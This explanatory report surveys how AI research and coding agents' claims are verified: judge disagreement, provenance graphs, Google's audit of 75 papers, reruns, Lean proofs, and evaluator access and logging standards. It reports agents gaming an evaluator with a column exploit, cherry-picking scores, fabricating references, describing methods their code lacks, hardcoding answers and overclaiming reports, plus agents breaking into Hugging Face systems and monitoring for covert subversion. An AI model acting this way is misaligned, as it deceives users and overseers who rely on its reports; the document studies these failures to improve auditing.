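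The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus's numbers. The judge applied only two or three traceability checks per paper, so the agent may get its headline numbers right and be less careful with the rest. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers and found some that were traceable but sat in crowded sentences, and some that the agent had calculated while writing and never saved. They consider the reason for the discrepancy an open question.

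### When two judges disagree

An integrity verdict on a whole paper also depends on the judge. In the regrading of 30 submissions mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 used the official instructions and rubric and passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. They agreed on 22 submissions. Of the other eight, Claude Opus 5.5 passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

Random variation between gradings probably doesn't explain this, because each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same submission. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards both companies' agents, especially Anthropic's. The share of individual checks it marked as failed was 8.6 percentage points lower for Anthropic's agents and 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's. But the difference between the companies could be chance, and the judges also ran in different harnesses.

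Nobody reviewed the 438 checks on which the judges disagreed, so it isn't known which judge is closer to a human expert. A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judge and the rubric. The reasons for each verdict are more useful than the total, because a reader can check a statement such as "the paper reports ten seeds, but the logs contain nine" against the files.

### Following a claim through the transcript

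When a program can't determine where a number came from, a person has to find the relevant steps in a transcript that may be very long. Kim and colleagues designed LEDGER to make this easier. It runs alongside a coding agent and arranges the transcript as a graph, a set of items joined by labelled links, so a reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the evidence.

| Layer | Contents | How LEDGER makes it |
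|---|---|---|
| Trace Records | Messages, tool calls, outputs and times, with links to the original transcript | An ordinary program copies and indexes them |
| Evidence Nodes | Single pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and artifacts such as files or plots | A language model groups the records |
| Workflow Nodes | Phases of the task, such as inspecting data, running an analysis or checking it | A language model groups the Evidence Nodes |

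The language model also adds the links, which are of six types: "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked_by" and "supports". For classifier B, the graph might show that the averaging script uses the eight results files and produces a summary, which supports the claim of 91.4%. The reviewer could then open the script and see that it selects the five highest scores.

The Trace Records are as reliable as the transcript they come from. Everything above them, including any "supports" link, is the model's interpretation. For example, the model might link the claim to seed 8's file because the file contains matching text, just as a text search would. The model also infers which files a command touched from the command's text and output, so it could miss a file that neither mentions.

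Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model's groupings and links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. LEDGER therefore lets reviewers inspect the original records and a log of how it built the graph. A reviewer who finds a gap can check whether the agent skipped a step or LEDGER failed to show it.

The evidence for LEDGER is two case studies, both using GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. In the air-quality analysis described earlier, the graph linked the reported daily pattern to the plot and tables, and those to the failed script and its repair.

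In the other case, the agent extended NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, with a function that finds a shortest path visiting given points in order. After its first tests passed, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points, fixed its own function, added a test and ran the tests again. The final report mentioned only one passing run, but the graph kept the two runs separate, so a reviewer could see which behaviour each had covered.

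These cases show how a reviewer could use the graph, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often the links are correct or whether they help reviewers find more errors. Rasheed and colleagues propose measures that would help answer such questions. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source, and provenance soundness is the share of cited sources that support their claims. Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

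The measures have to be used together. If a graph linked B's 91.4% directly to seed 8's file, the link would count towards coverage but reduce soundness. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. By that count, the wrong link to seed 8 would look easier to audit than the correct path through the script and its eight inputs.

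## Does the code do what the report says, and does the result come back?

A reported number can trace to a results file even if the report describes a different method from the one that produced it. Suppose the report on classifier B, from the earlier invented example, describes a neural network, but the code trains a much simpler model. Every reported accuracy would still match its file. Somebody has to compare the description with the code to catch this. Running the code again is a separate check of whether it produces the same result.

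### Google's audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues at Google ran both checks in their CoE Integrity Audit, named after the Chain-of-Evidence standard behind ScientistOne. They audited 15 papers from each of five research systems. Each system worked three times on each of five computing problems, such as cutting the cost of data transfers in a cloud network. All five systems used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each problem came with an evaluator, a program that scores solutions.

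The audit has four parts:

- Score verification: the auditors run the submitted code on the official evaluator and compare the result with the score in the paper.
- Specification violation: language model judges read the code for breaches of the task's rules, such as answers written directly into the program, and the majority decides.
- Reference verification: a program looks up each bibliography entry in scholarly databases, and a language model examines near matches. An entry that matches no record counts as invented.
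- Method-code alignment: language model judges read the paper's method section beside the code. A paper may leave out details, and it fails only if most judges find that it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
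| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 (42%) | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (2%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 (92%) | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (21%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 (93%) |

The score check covers 12 papers per system. The auditors left out the three papers on one of the five problems because its score includes the program's running time, so they couldn't expect the same score on different hardware.

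ScientistOne's makers also designed the audit and built the system around the standard it tests, which partly explains its lead. They also had to adapt the other four systems to problems none of them was designed for. The AI Scientist v2 fitted worst, because its instructions assume the task is to train a model. Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of comparisons on task rules and on method-code alignment.

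People confirmed every failure in the first three columns, but only a sample of the alignment verdicts. Nobody searched systematically for failures that the audit had missed, and at least two papers with a known problem passed. On a task about arranging tables, three systems found the same exploit. They raised the score by moving values into the wrong columns, which the evaluator doesn't detect because it only counts rows and characters. The judges flagged AI-Researcher's paper but passed DeepScientist's, to which two of five judges objected, and ScientistOne's, to which one of five objected. ScientistOne's clean record on task rules therefore includes a paper that its makers know contains the exploit.

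### Why scores failed to come back

A rerun can fail even if the agent didn't invent the score. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them. The system had also used a modified evaluator for one problem, and random variation of 2% to 3% accounted for other mismatches.

The AI Scientist v2 had a more serious problem. In four of its seven failures, the paper reported a score from a different version of the code than the one submitted. In one case, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an experiment with part of the method removed. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, although one of the four papers reported a lower score than its submitted code achieved.

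In two other failures, the program tuned its own settings only if the user had switched on an option. The option was off in the auditors' setup, so one program scored 22.34 instead of 26.26. The original score was real, but readers could reproduce it only if they knew about the option.

DeepScientist's one failure was a mistake of interpretation. The paper treated a cost as a score where higher is better, so the worst result looked like the best.

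### A plausible score from a fictional method

An AutoResearchClaw paper on scheduling database transactions shows why the score and the method need separate checks. It reported a score of 3,311, but the auditors' reruns averaged 3,214, which is about 3% lower and just outside the permitted margin.

The paper attributes this score to a system called STAR, which encodes conflicts between transactions as bits, estimates costs with a quick formula and spaces out the most contested transactions. The code instead tracks conflicts with ordinary sets, runs the full simulator every time and places transactions by a different rule. The score would have passed with a slightly wider margin, but a reader who built STAR from the paper would still have written a program that differs from the code.

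AutoResearchClaw's design makes such errors likely. It generates code and writes the paper in separate phases. The writing agent sees information about the experiments but not the program's logic, so it has to guess how the program works. ScientistOne's writing process has access to the code, but as noted earlier, one of its papers still described a search method that didn't exist.

### When the work departs from the plan

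The code can also differ from the plan the agent wrote before starting. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. Each agent chose its own research idea, planned experiments within a known time and hardware budget, ran them and wrote the paper. Two of the researchers then jointly compared each paper with its files.

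They recorded a plan/execution mismatch if the work differed from the plan or from the resulting paper. For example, the code might lack a baseline named in the plan, or the agent might never have run a promised experiment. They separately recorded papers whose numbers or settings contradicted the agent's files.

| Agent | Experiments planned per paper | Plan/execution mismatch | Paper contradicts files |
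|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10.6 | 17.9% | 31% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5.7 | 20.5% | 5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 13.2 | 33.3% | 77% |

Overall, 23.9% of the papers had a plan/execution mismatch. A mismatch isn't always a misreport, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan and can say so in the paper. Codex departed from its plans slightly more often than Claude Code, but its papers contradicted its files far less often.

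An agent can also have a low mismatch rate because it planned few experiments. Codex planned the fewest, and Zhang and colleagues judged 41.0% of its papers to have too little experimental evidence, compared with 25.6% for Claude Code. Kimi Code planned the most and often failed to carry out its plan. Newer models have since replaced all three tested, so the rates may have changed.

### Why a reviewer needs more than the paper

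A paper can be just as coherent when nobody has implemented the algorithm it describes. In Google's audit, one AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a problem whose scores run from 0 to 1, and its code crashed when the auditors ran it. The system had replaced the official measure with its own. The paper defined this measure, compared the method with a baseline and drew reasonable conclusions, so a reviewer who didn't know the official scale would have had little reason to object.

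Zhang and colleagues gave all 117 papers to an automated reviewer that sees only the manuscript. On a ten-point scale, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, compared with 5.59 for papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted and 5.34 for papers it had rejected. By these scores, Claude Code's work looked about as good as a typical human submission, but the reviewer barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Its averages for the two groups differed by 0.25 points, while human reviewers' averages differed by 1.52.

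Reviewers with access to the code and logs scored Claude Code's papers 0.85 points lower, Codex's 0.42 lower and Kimi Code's 0.86 lower. These were different reviewers with different instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. After inspecting everything by hand, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks from published papers. A judging agent read the files from all 800 runs and found that in 72.1% of them, the code differed from the method the research agent had claimed to use. The evidence was usually in the run's own folder, but the research agent hadn't compared it with its report.

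The exact rate depends on the judging agent, which makes mistakes. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, it found 80.7% of the failures. A language model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5%. The judging agent also had a detailed rubric, so access to the files may not account for all of the improvement.

A grader that looks only at the conclusion can miss the problem. In an economics task, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 found the original study and called its design replicable. The study calculated an index of countries' export strengths, used a statistical model to compare changes over time, and tested one of the model's assumptions. The agent didn't calculate the index or fit the model, so it had no model assumption to test. It used a simpler measure based on China's share of the value added in trade. Its conclusion happened to point in the same direction as the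 study's, and the grader gave it full marks.

Choosing another method isn't dishonest in itself, and Fei and colleagues classify this case as a failure to apply what the agent had found. But a reader can't tell from the full marks which method the agent used.

### What running the work again can settle

Deterministic code produces the same output whenever it receives the same input, so a reader can replay it exactly. The reader needs the same code, data, settings and software versions, and the same seed if the program makes random choices. Testing classifier B's saved model on the same examples should give the reported accuracy. If it doesn't, either the setup has changed or the report is wrong.

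Other results vary from run to run. A program might not let the user set a seed, or its score might depend on how quickly different parts of the computer finish their work. The reader then needs a tolerance, a margin within which two results count as the same. Meng and colleagues ran the evaluator five times on each solution and used:

`tolerance = max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)`

Here s̄ is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. The margin is at least 1% and grows if the scores are noisy.

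A tolerance can hide a misreport that an exact replay would expose. In the earlier audit of classifier B, the agent reported 91.4%, but the five runs required by the method averaged 90.4%. Suppose an auditor trains B five more times with new seeds and gets the same mean and the same standard deviation, 1.3 points. The tolerance is then about 4.3%, so any reported score from 86.5% to 94.4% would pass. Even a narrower margin suited to an average of five runs, about 1.8 points, would accept 91.4%. If the auditor can replay seeds 1 to 5 exactly, they will get a mean of 90.4% and see that the reported score is wrong.

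Language model outputs are harder to replay. Text generation is often partly random, and a provider may change or withdraw a model, so the same prompt may produce a different answer next month. A reader can still take the model's saved reply and repeat everything that ordinary software did with it, such as running the code it contained or calculating a score. Zhu and Chang's verifier replayed many of the simulated hotel sales this way.

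Suppose a language model graded 100 answers and the agent reported an average grade of 82. Replaying the analysis from the saved grades can confirm the average, but not that the model gave those grades or would give them again. Confirming that the model gave them would require an independent record of its replies. Having the model grade the answers several more times would measure how consistent its grading is, but wouldn't reproduce the original run.

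### How much research systems release

Readers often lack what they need for an exact replay. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined the public materials for 24 automated research systems and found that 20 (83%) had released their code, but only nine (38%) had released seeds or execution traces. Fewer may have released both.

Because the seeds are missing, a reader may be able to repeat a random experiment only approximately. A replay that starts from recorded model output may be impossible without the traces.

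Ding and colleagues didn't test whether the released code runs. AutoResearchClaw's missing helper files show that it may not, so the share of systems whose results a reader could reproduce is probably below 83%.

### Mistakes that come back unchanged

A rerun repeats the original mistakes. If the agent tested B on B's training data, a rerun would reproduce the inflated accuracy exactly. Similarly, DeepScientist's program with the column exploit passed Google's score check because the official evaluator gave it the same undeserved score again.

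The same thing can happen when an agent compares its method with a broken baseline. In one of Fei and colleagues' cases, an agent forecasting energy demand for heating and cooling reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was correct, but the neural network was only slightly better than always predicting the average. The agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable" for this reason in its own review, but still put the 22.4% in the abstract. Rerunning the same code could confirm the figure but wouldn't make the comparison more meaningful.

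The researchers found a poorly chosen measure in 68.1% of the runs, so a reader should check whether the measure answers the research question before trying to reproduce its value.

Rerunning the program may not repeat the research. In a task on correcting errors in quantum computers, the agent had to search for the arrangement with the lowest error rate. Its program contained a real search but ran it only if the user switched on an option, which was off throughout the evaluation. By default, the program wrote out a stored answer, so every ordinary rerun would return the same answer without testing whether the search could find it.

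The agent had described this in the program's comments, so anyone who read the code could have found it. An auditor could then turn on the search, or delete the stored answer and check whether the program still produced a result.

### Results that carry their own proof

Readers can check some results without repeating the work that led to them. If an agent reports two factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them and compare the product with that number. This check works regardless of how the agent found the factors or whether it kept honest records.

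Proof assistants such as Lean let readers check a mathematical proof without trusting the person or agent that wrote it. Whoever writes the proof states it and the theorem in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and a small set of accepted axioms. Readers can run the check again on another computer, though they still have to trust Lean. The method doesn't extend to ordinary experimental claims, such as a model's accuracy, because these depend on the data and on what happened during training.

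In December 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous changes of shape also matches it under smooth ones. The proof constructs a counterexample, known as an exotic sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a separate public build reported that Lean had accepted the proof, with only Lean's standard axioms and no unproved steps.

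A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the report says. If the file defined "sphere" incorrectly, Lean could accept a valid proof about the wrong object. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compared the formal statement with the standard conjecture and found that the statement covers the right class of spaces and says that a counterexample exists. The audit had not yet examined every definition the statement depends on.

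Go Check Yourself also searched 1,931 files for extra axioms and for "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. It found neither outside a template file, which it excluded. The site had not yet run Lean itself, so support for the proof comes from the public build, and the site's audit supports the reading of the statement.

The Lean proof shows that at least one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. It doesn't cover further results claimed in the six papers OpenAI released with it, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres. It also takes a different route from the main paper, as GeekRadar points out, so it doesn't check that paper's argument, which specialists have only begun to examine.

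A correct Lean proof can even accompany an incorrect written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple theorem: `x³ − x² − x + 1` is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that used the wrong factorisation:

`wrong: (x − 1)(x + 1)²`

`right: (x − 1)²(x + 1)`

The two differ at x = 0, where the wrong version gives −1 and the right one gives 1. The researchers asked the model to turn the written argument into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation instead of the wrong one, and the resulting proof was valid. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the written argument was sound.

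They found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had published both versions in September 2026. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

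Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician can rely on the theorem but should check any intermediate result from the paper before using it elsewhere.

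## What do companies, platforms and standards bodies require?

At the end of 2026, few if any rules require an agent's report to link its claims to evidence. The main legal duty, in the European Union's AI Act, concerns event logs and doesn't apply until December 2027. Some coding agents provide evidence with their reports, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access on terms that vary by evaluator. Standards bodies have published non-binding drafts.

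### Evidence that coding agents offer

OpenAI trained Codex, its coding agent, to cite terminal logs and files so that users can check its work, according to OpenAI's *Codex system card*. OpenAI's launch announcement also mentioned citations of test outputs. In the cloud version, each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment with a copy of the user's code, where Codex can edit files and run tests.

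These citations link claims written by Codex to output from the programs it runs, but Codex chooses which output to cite. A user who follows the citation for "All tests pass" can see whether that test run passed, but won't learn of an earlier failure that Codex didn't cite. Training also doesn't block a claim that has no citation, whereas a gate such as EviBound's does.

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Manual* relies on users to specify much of the checking in their instructions. It advises them to tell Codex what must be true before a task counts as done, such as certain tests passing. A sample bug-fixing prompt tells Codex to run the smallest relevant set of tests and "Report the commands and results." The commands are more useful than the results because a reader can run them again.

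On long tasks, Codex may compact its context by summarising earlier material and discarding less relevant details. A report written afterwards may depend on that summary, even if a full log still exists. OpenAI lists audit logs among the features of its Enterprise and Edu plans.

Google takes a different approach with Antigravity, its platform for coding agents. Under the heading "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", Google argues that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious and that users should look at items the agent prepares. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes these items.

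| Item | When it appears | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation plan | Before coding | The agent |
| Task list | Before coding | The agent |
| Code diff (a display of changed lines) | During coding | The agent writes the changes, and software can recompute the diff |
| Screenshot or browser recording | After coding | Software captures the screen, and the agent chooses what to show |
| Walkthrough | After coding | The agent |

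The walkthrough is the agent's final report. It summarises how the agent verified the program and, according to Google, also covers the completed features and the validation results. In Google's example, the agent builds a to-do list application, opens it in a browser and adds some tasks. A recording of this is better evidence than a written claim that the application works, but it shows only what the agent tried. It wouldn't show whether the tasks were still there after a restart unless the agent had tested that.

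The implementation plan could serve as a recorded method, because the user can comment on it and approve it before the agent writes any code, but someone still has to compare the finished work with it. Antigravity lets users accept all the changes without opening them, and an agent that has strayed from its plan may still describe the plan in its report, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. Users who doubt a walkthrough therefore need to see the tool calls, which Google encourages them to skip in its slogan.

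Both products offer evidence but don't guarantee it for every claim. Nor does Hugging Face, where a score can appear without a verified badge. Evidence can also get weaker when a main agent delegates work. If a subagent reports that it has read every file, the main agent may repeat this without checking, and citing the subagent's message would show only that the subagent made the claim. In OverclaimBench, most incomplete reviews came with misleading reports even when subagents did part of the reading.

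### Why evaluators want the logs

Tests of agents usually report only whether the agent passed. An agent may pass by taking a shortcut, such as finding a stored answer, or fail because of a fault in the harness. It may also do something dangerous during a test it passes, and its score may be a poor predictor of how it would do in real use. An evaluator has to read the logs to tell these cases apart.

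Outside evaluators can do this only if the company gives them access. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept independent assessment when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Their agreements concern the safety of models and company practices, a broader subject than a single agent's report, but the same questions arise about who chooses the records and what a reader gets to see.

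### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits.

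METR's access is the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Evaluator named | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Readers still can't judge the missing evidence, but they can learn that it exists and whether METR objects to its removal.

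SecureBio is in a weaker position. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and can't publish the result unless Anthropic agrees. If no review appears, readers can't tell whether SecureBio found a problem. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish its findings. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo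 Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers.

Apollo's assignment comes closest to an audit of specific claims. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that a team of six will assess over four months:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
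- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The third claim covers every internal use of the models, so it has the same problem that Zhao and colleagues describe for logs. One confirmed attempt would contradict the claim, but supporting it would take records of every attempt. The materials OpenAI has promised for the first stage include behaviour its monitoring systems have flagged, but that set would leave out any attempt the monitors missed.

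Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

Under a further rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that. The rule guards against publishing office rumours as findings, but it also lets the company under assessment decide whether an employee's account counts as evidence.

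Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. These staff will see a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, a large number of transcripts, and the unedited reasoning of a handful of models. At least one of these models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about such models. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report.

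Two other terms partly compensate for these limits. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it, and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can use this information much as they would use the "not checked" field in a verification record.

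### Disputes over access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

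OpenAI also pointed out that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. Anthropic had made the same point in September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced another evaluation partnership. Without a shared standard, each company sets or negotiates its own terms. For example, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay can be reasonable if publishing a weakness would help attackers, but readers should still be told whether a report describes the system before or after the fix.

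Access is also of limited use without enough time. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face in July, three outside investigators spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An audit of agents' logs may therefore contain claims by other agents that need checking.

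### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao and colleagues, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. Not every agent is high-risk. One that ranks job applicants may be, but one that compares two classifiers for a research paper probably isn't.

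Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Suppose a recruitment agent reports that it judged 300 applicants by the same criteria. Its log might show that it opened 300 applications and gave each a score. That would record events but wouldn't show which criteria the agent used. The agent's own software might also write the whole log, leaving an outsider with no second record to compare it with.

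Article 14, which applies from the same dates, requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Zhao and colleagues note that a log of someone clicking "confirm" is not evidence that the person understood the limitations or was aware of the bias.

Technical standards on AI system logging may fill in some of the detail. In September 2026, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 was at the final-draft stage, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 was awaiting approval.

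### Drafts from NIST and the IETF

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two drafts in the summer of 2026. NIST AI 300-1, from July, offers templates for publicly documenting AI datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. An agent is a model combined with tools, permissions and approval steps, so the templates have no defined place to record details such as which actions needed a person's approval. Two agents with the same model documentation could behave differently if only one had to ask before sending an email.

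NIST AI 200-2, from August, is a framework for evaluating AI systems. It cautions that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", so a score may reflect something narrower than the quality a reader cares about. Zhao submitted a comment asking NIST to have evaluation records state exactly what was evaluated. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a score belongs to the version of the agent now on sale.

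The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working-group draft, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act. In AIMS, an authorization server issues permissions to the agent. A confirmation that a user clicks in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorization by itself. This distinction decided the case of the email to the press address.

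AIMS also requires audit records, so that someone can reconstruct what an agent did and what it had permission to do. The records must be tamper-evident and contain at least seven fields. One field is the action requested, but none of the seven has to include the details that determine its effect. A record could therefore show that an agent asked to send an email but omit the recipient. For classifier B, the records could show eight requests to start a training job but omit the seeds, which an auditor would need to find the five runs that the method required.

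The security project OWASP, in its list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, recommends logging these details. But an organisation using AIMS would have to add them itself, and write both the policy that the agent must follow and the criteria for judging whether it did.

### What a single author's draft can and can't do

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes a format for signed, hash-chained records of agents' actions. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. Under the proposal, a verifier returns one of three verdicts: valid, invalid or unverifiable. If it can't complete its check, it must not return "valid".

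The format requires an agent's software to record actions that failed, timed out or were refused as well as those that succeeded, because a log of successes can't show that a safeguard ever stopped anything. For a tool call, the signature covers a hash of the inputs, whereas the AIVS format leaves the inputs unprotected. Each record also contains a fingerprint of the requested action, excluding its outcome. An approval system can compute the same fingerprint beforehand, so a verifier can confirm that the recorded request matches the approved one.

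The format records less about shell commands, which coding agents use constantly. It stores the command, the folder and optionally the exit code, but has no field for the output. If the agent ran a script that printed B's accuracy, the record could show that the script finished without an error, but not that it printed 91.4%. If the agent then opened a results file, the record could include that file's hash. Whoever operates the agent's software signs the record, so a reader has to trust that operator to record events correctly.

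The draft has little authority. According to its status notice, Internet-Drafts last for at most six months, other documents may replace them at any time, and people should cite them only as "work in progress". Msebenzi's draft expires on 29 January 2027. Its intended status is "informational", so it wouldn't become an internet standard even if the IETF published it in that form.

An Internet-Draft's file name usually shows whether a working group has adopted it. Msebenzi's draft, draft-msebenzi-evidence-action-00, is named after its author, while AIMS, draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00, is named after the working group that adopted it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change or never become a standard. In either draft, "MUST" sets a condition for software that claims to follow the draft, but creates no legal duty. A vendor that advertises "IETF-compliant audit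 logs" on the basis of such a draft overstates the draft's authority.

### Logged events and supported claims

Most of these rules and drafts call for a record of what happened but leave others to connect that record to the statements in a report.

| Source | Standing | What it connects to evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Codex citations | Product feature | Statements in the report that Codex chooses to cite |
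| Antigravity walkthroughs | Product feature | The agent's account of its checks, if it includes a screenshot or recording |
| Apollo's assessment | Agreement with OpenAI | Four claims about OpenAI's models |
| Article 12 | Law, applying from December 2027 | No particular claim; systems must be able to log events |
| AIMS | Working-group draft | Judgments on whether an agent followed its policy, which must use recorded evidence |
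| The evidence.* format | One author's draft | No claim in a report; it records actions |

Zhao and colleagues propose two changes to standards that would make logs more useful for checking claims. Standards could bind each approval to the exact details of the action, such as an email's recipient and attachment. They could also ask every organisation to name, for each type of important action, a second system that records it, such as a mail gateway, and to routinely compare that system's records with the agent's. This creates a privacy risk, because another system would hold data about people's emails or purchases. The researchers therefore suggest that the second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim, with limits on who can read it and how long it is kept.

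Before buying an agent, a company can ask the vendor to put its claims in the checkable form that Zhao and colleagues describe, without waiting for a standard to require it. The company can also ask whether its own auditor may obtain the records behind those claims. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking vendors that advertise tamper-proof logs which record the agent doesn't write.
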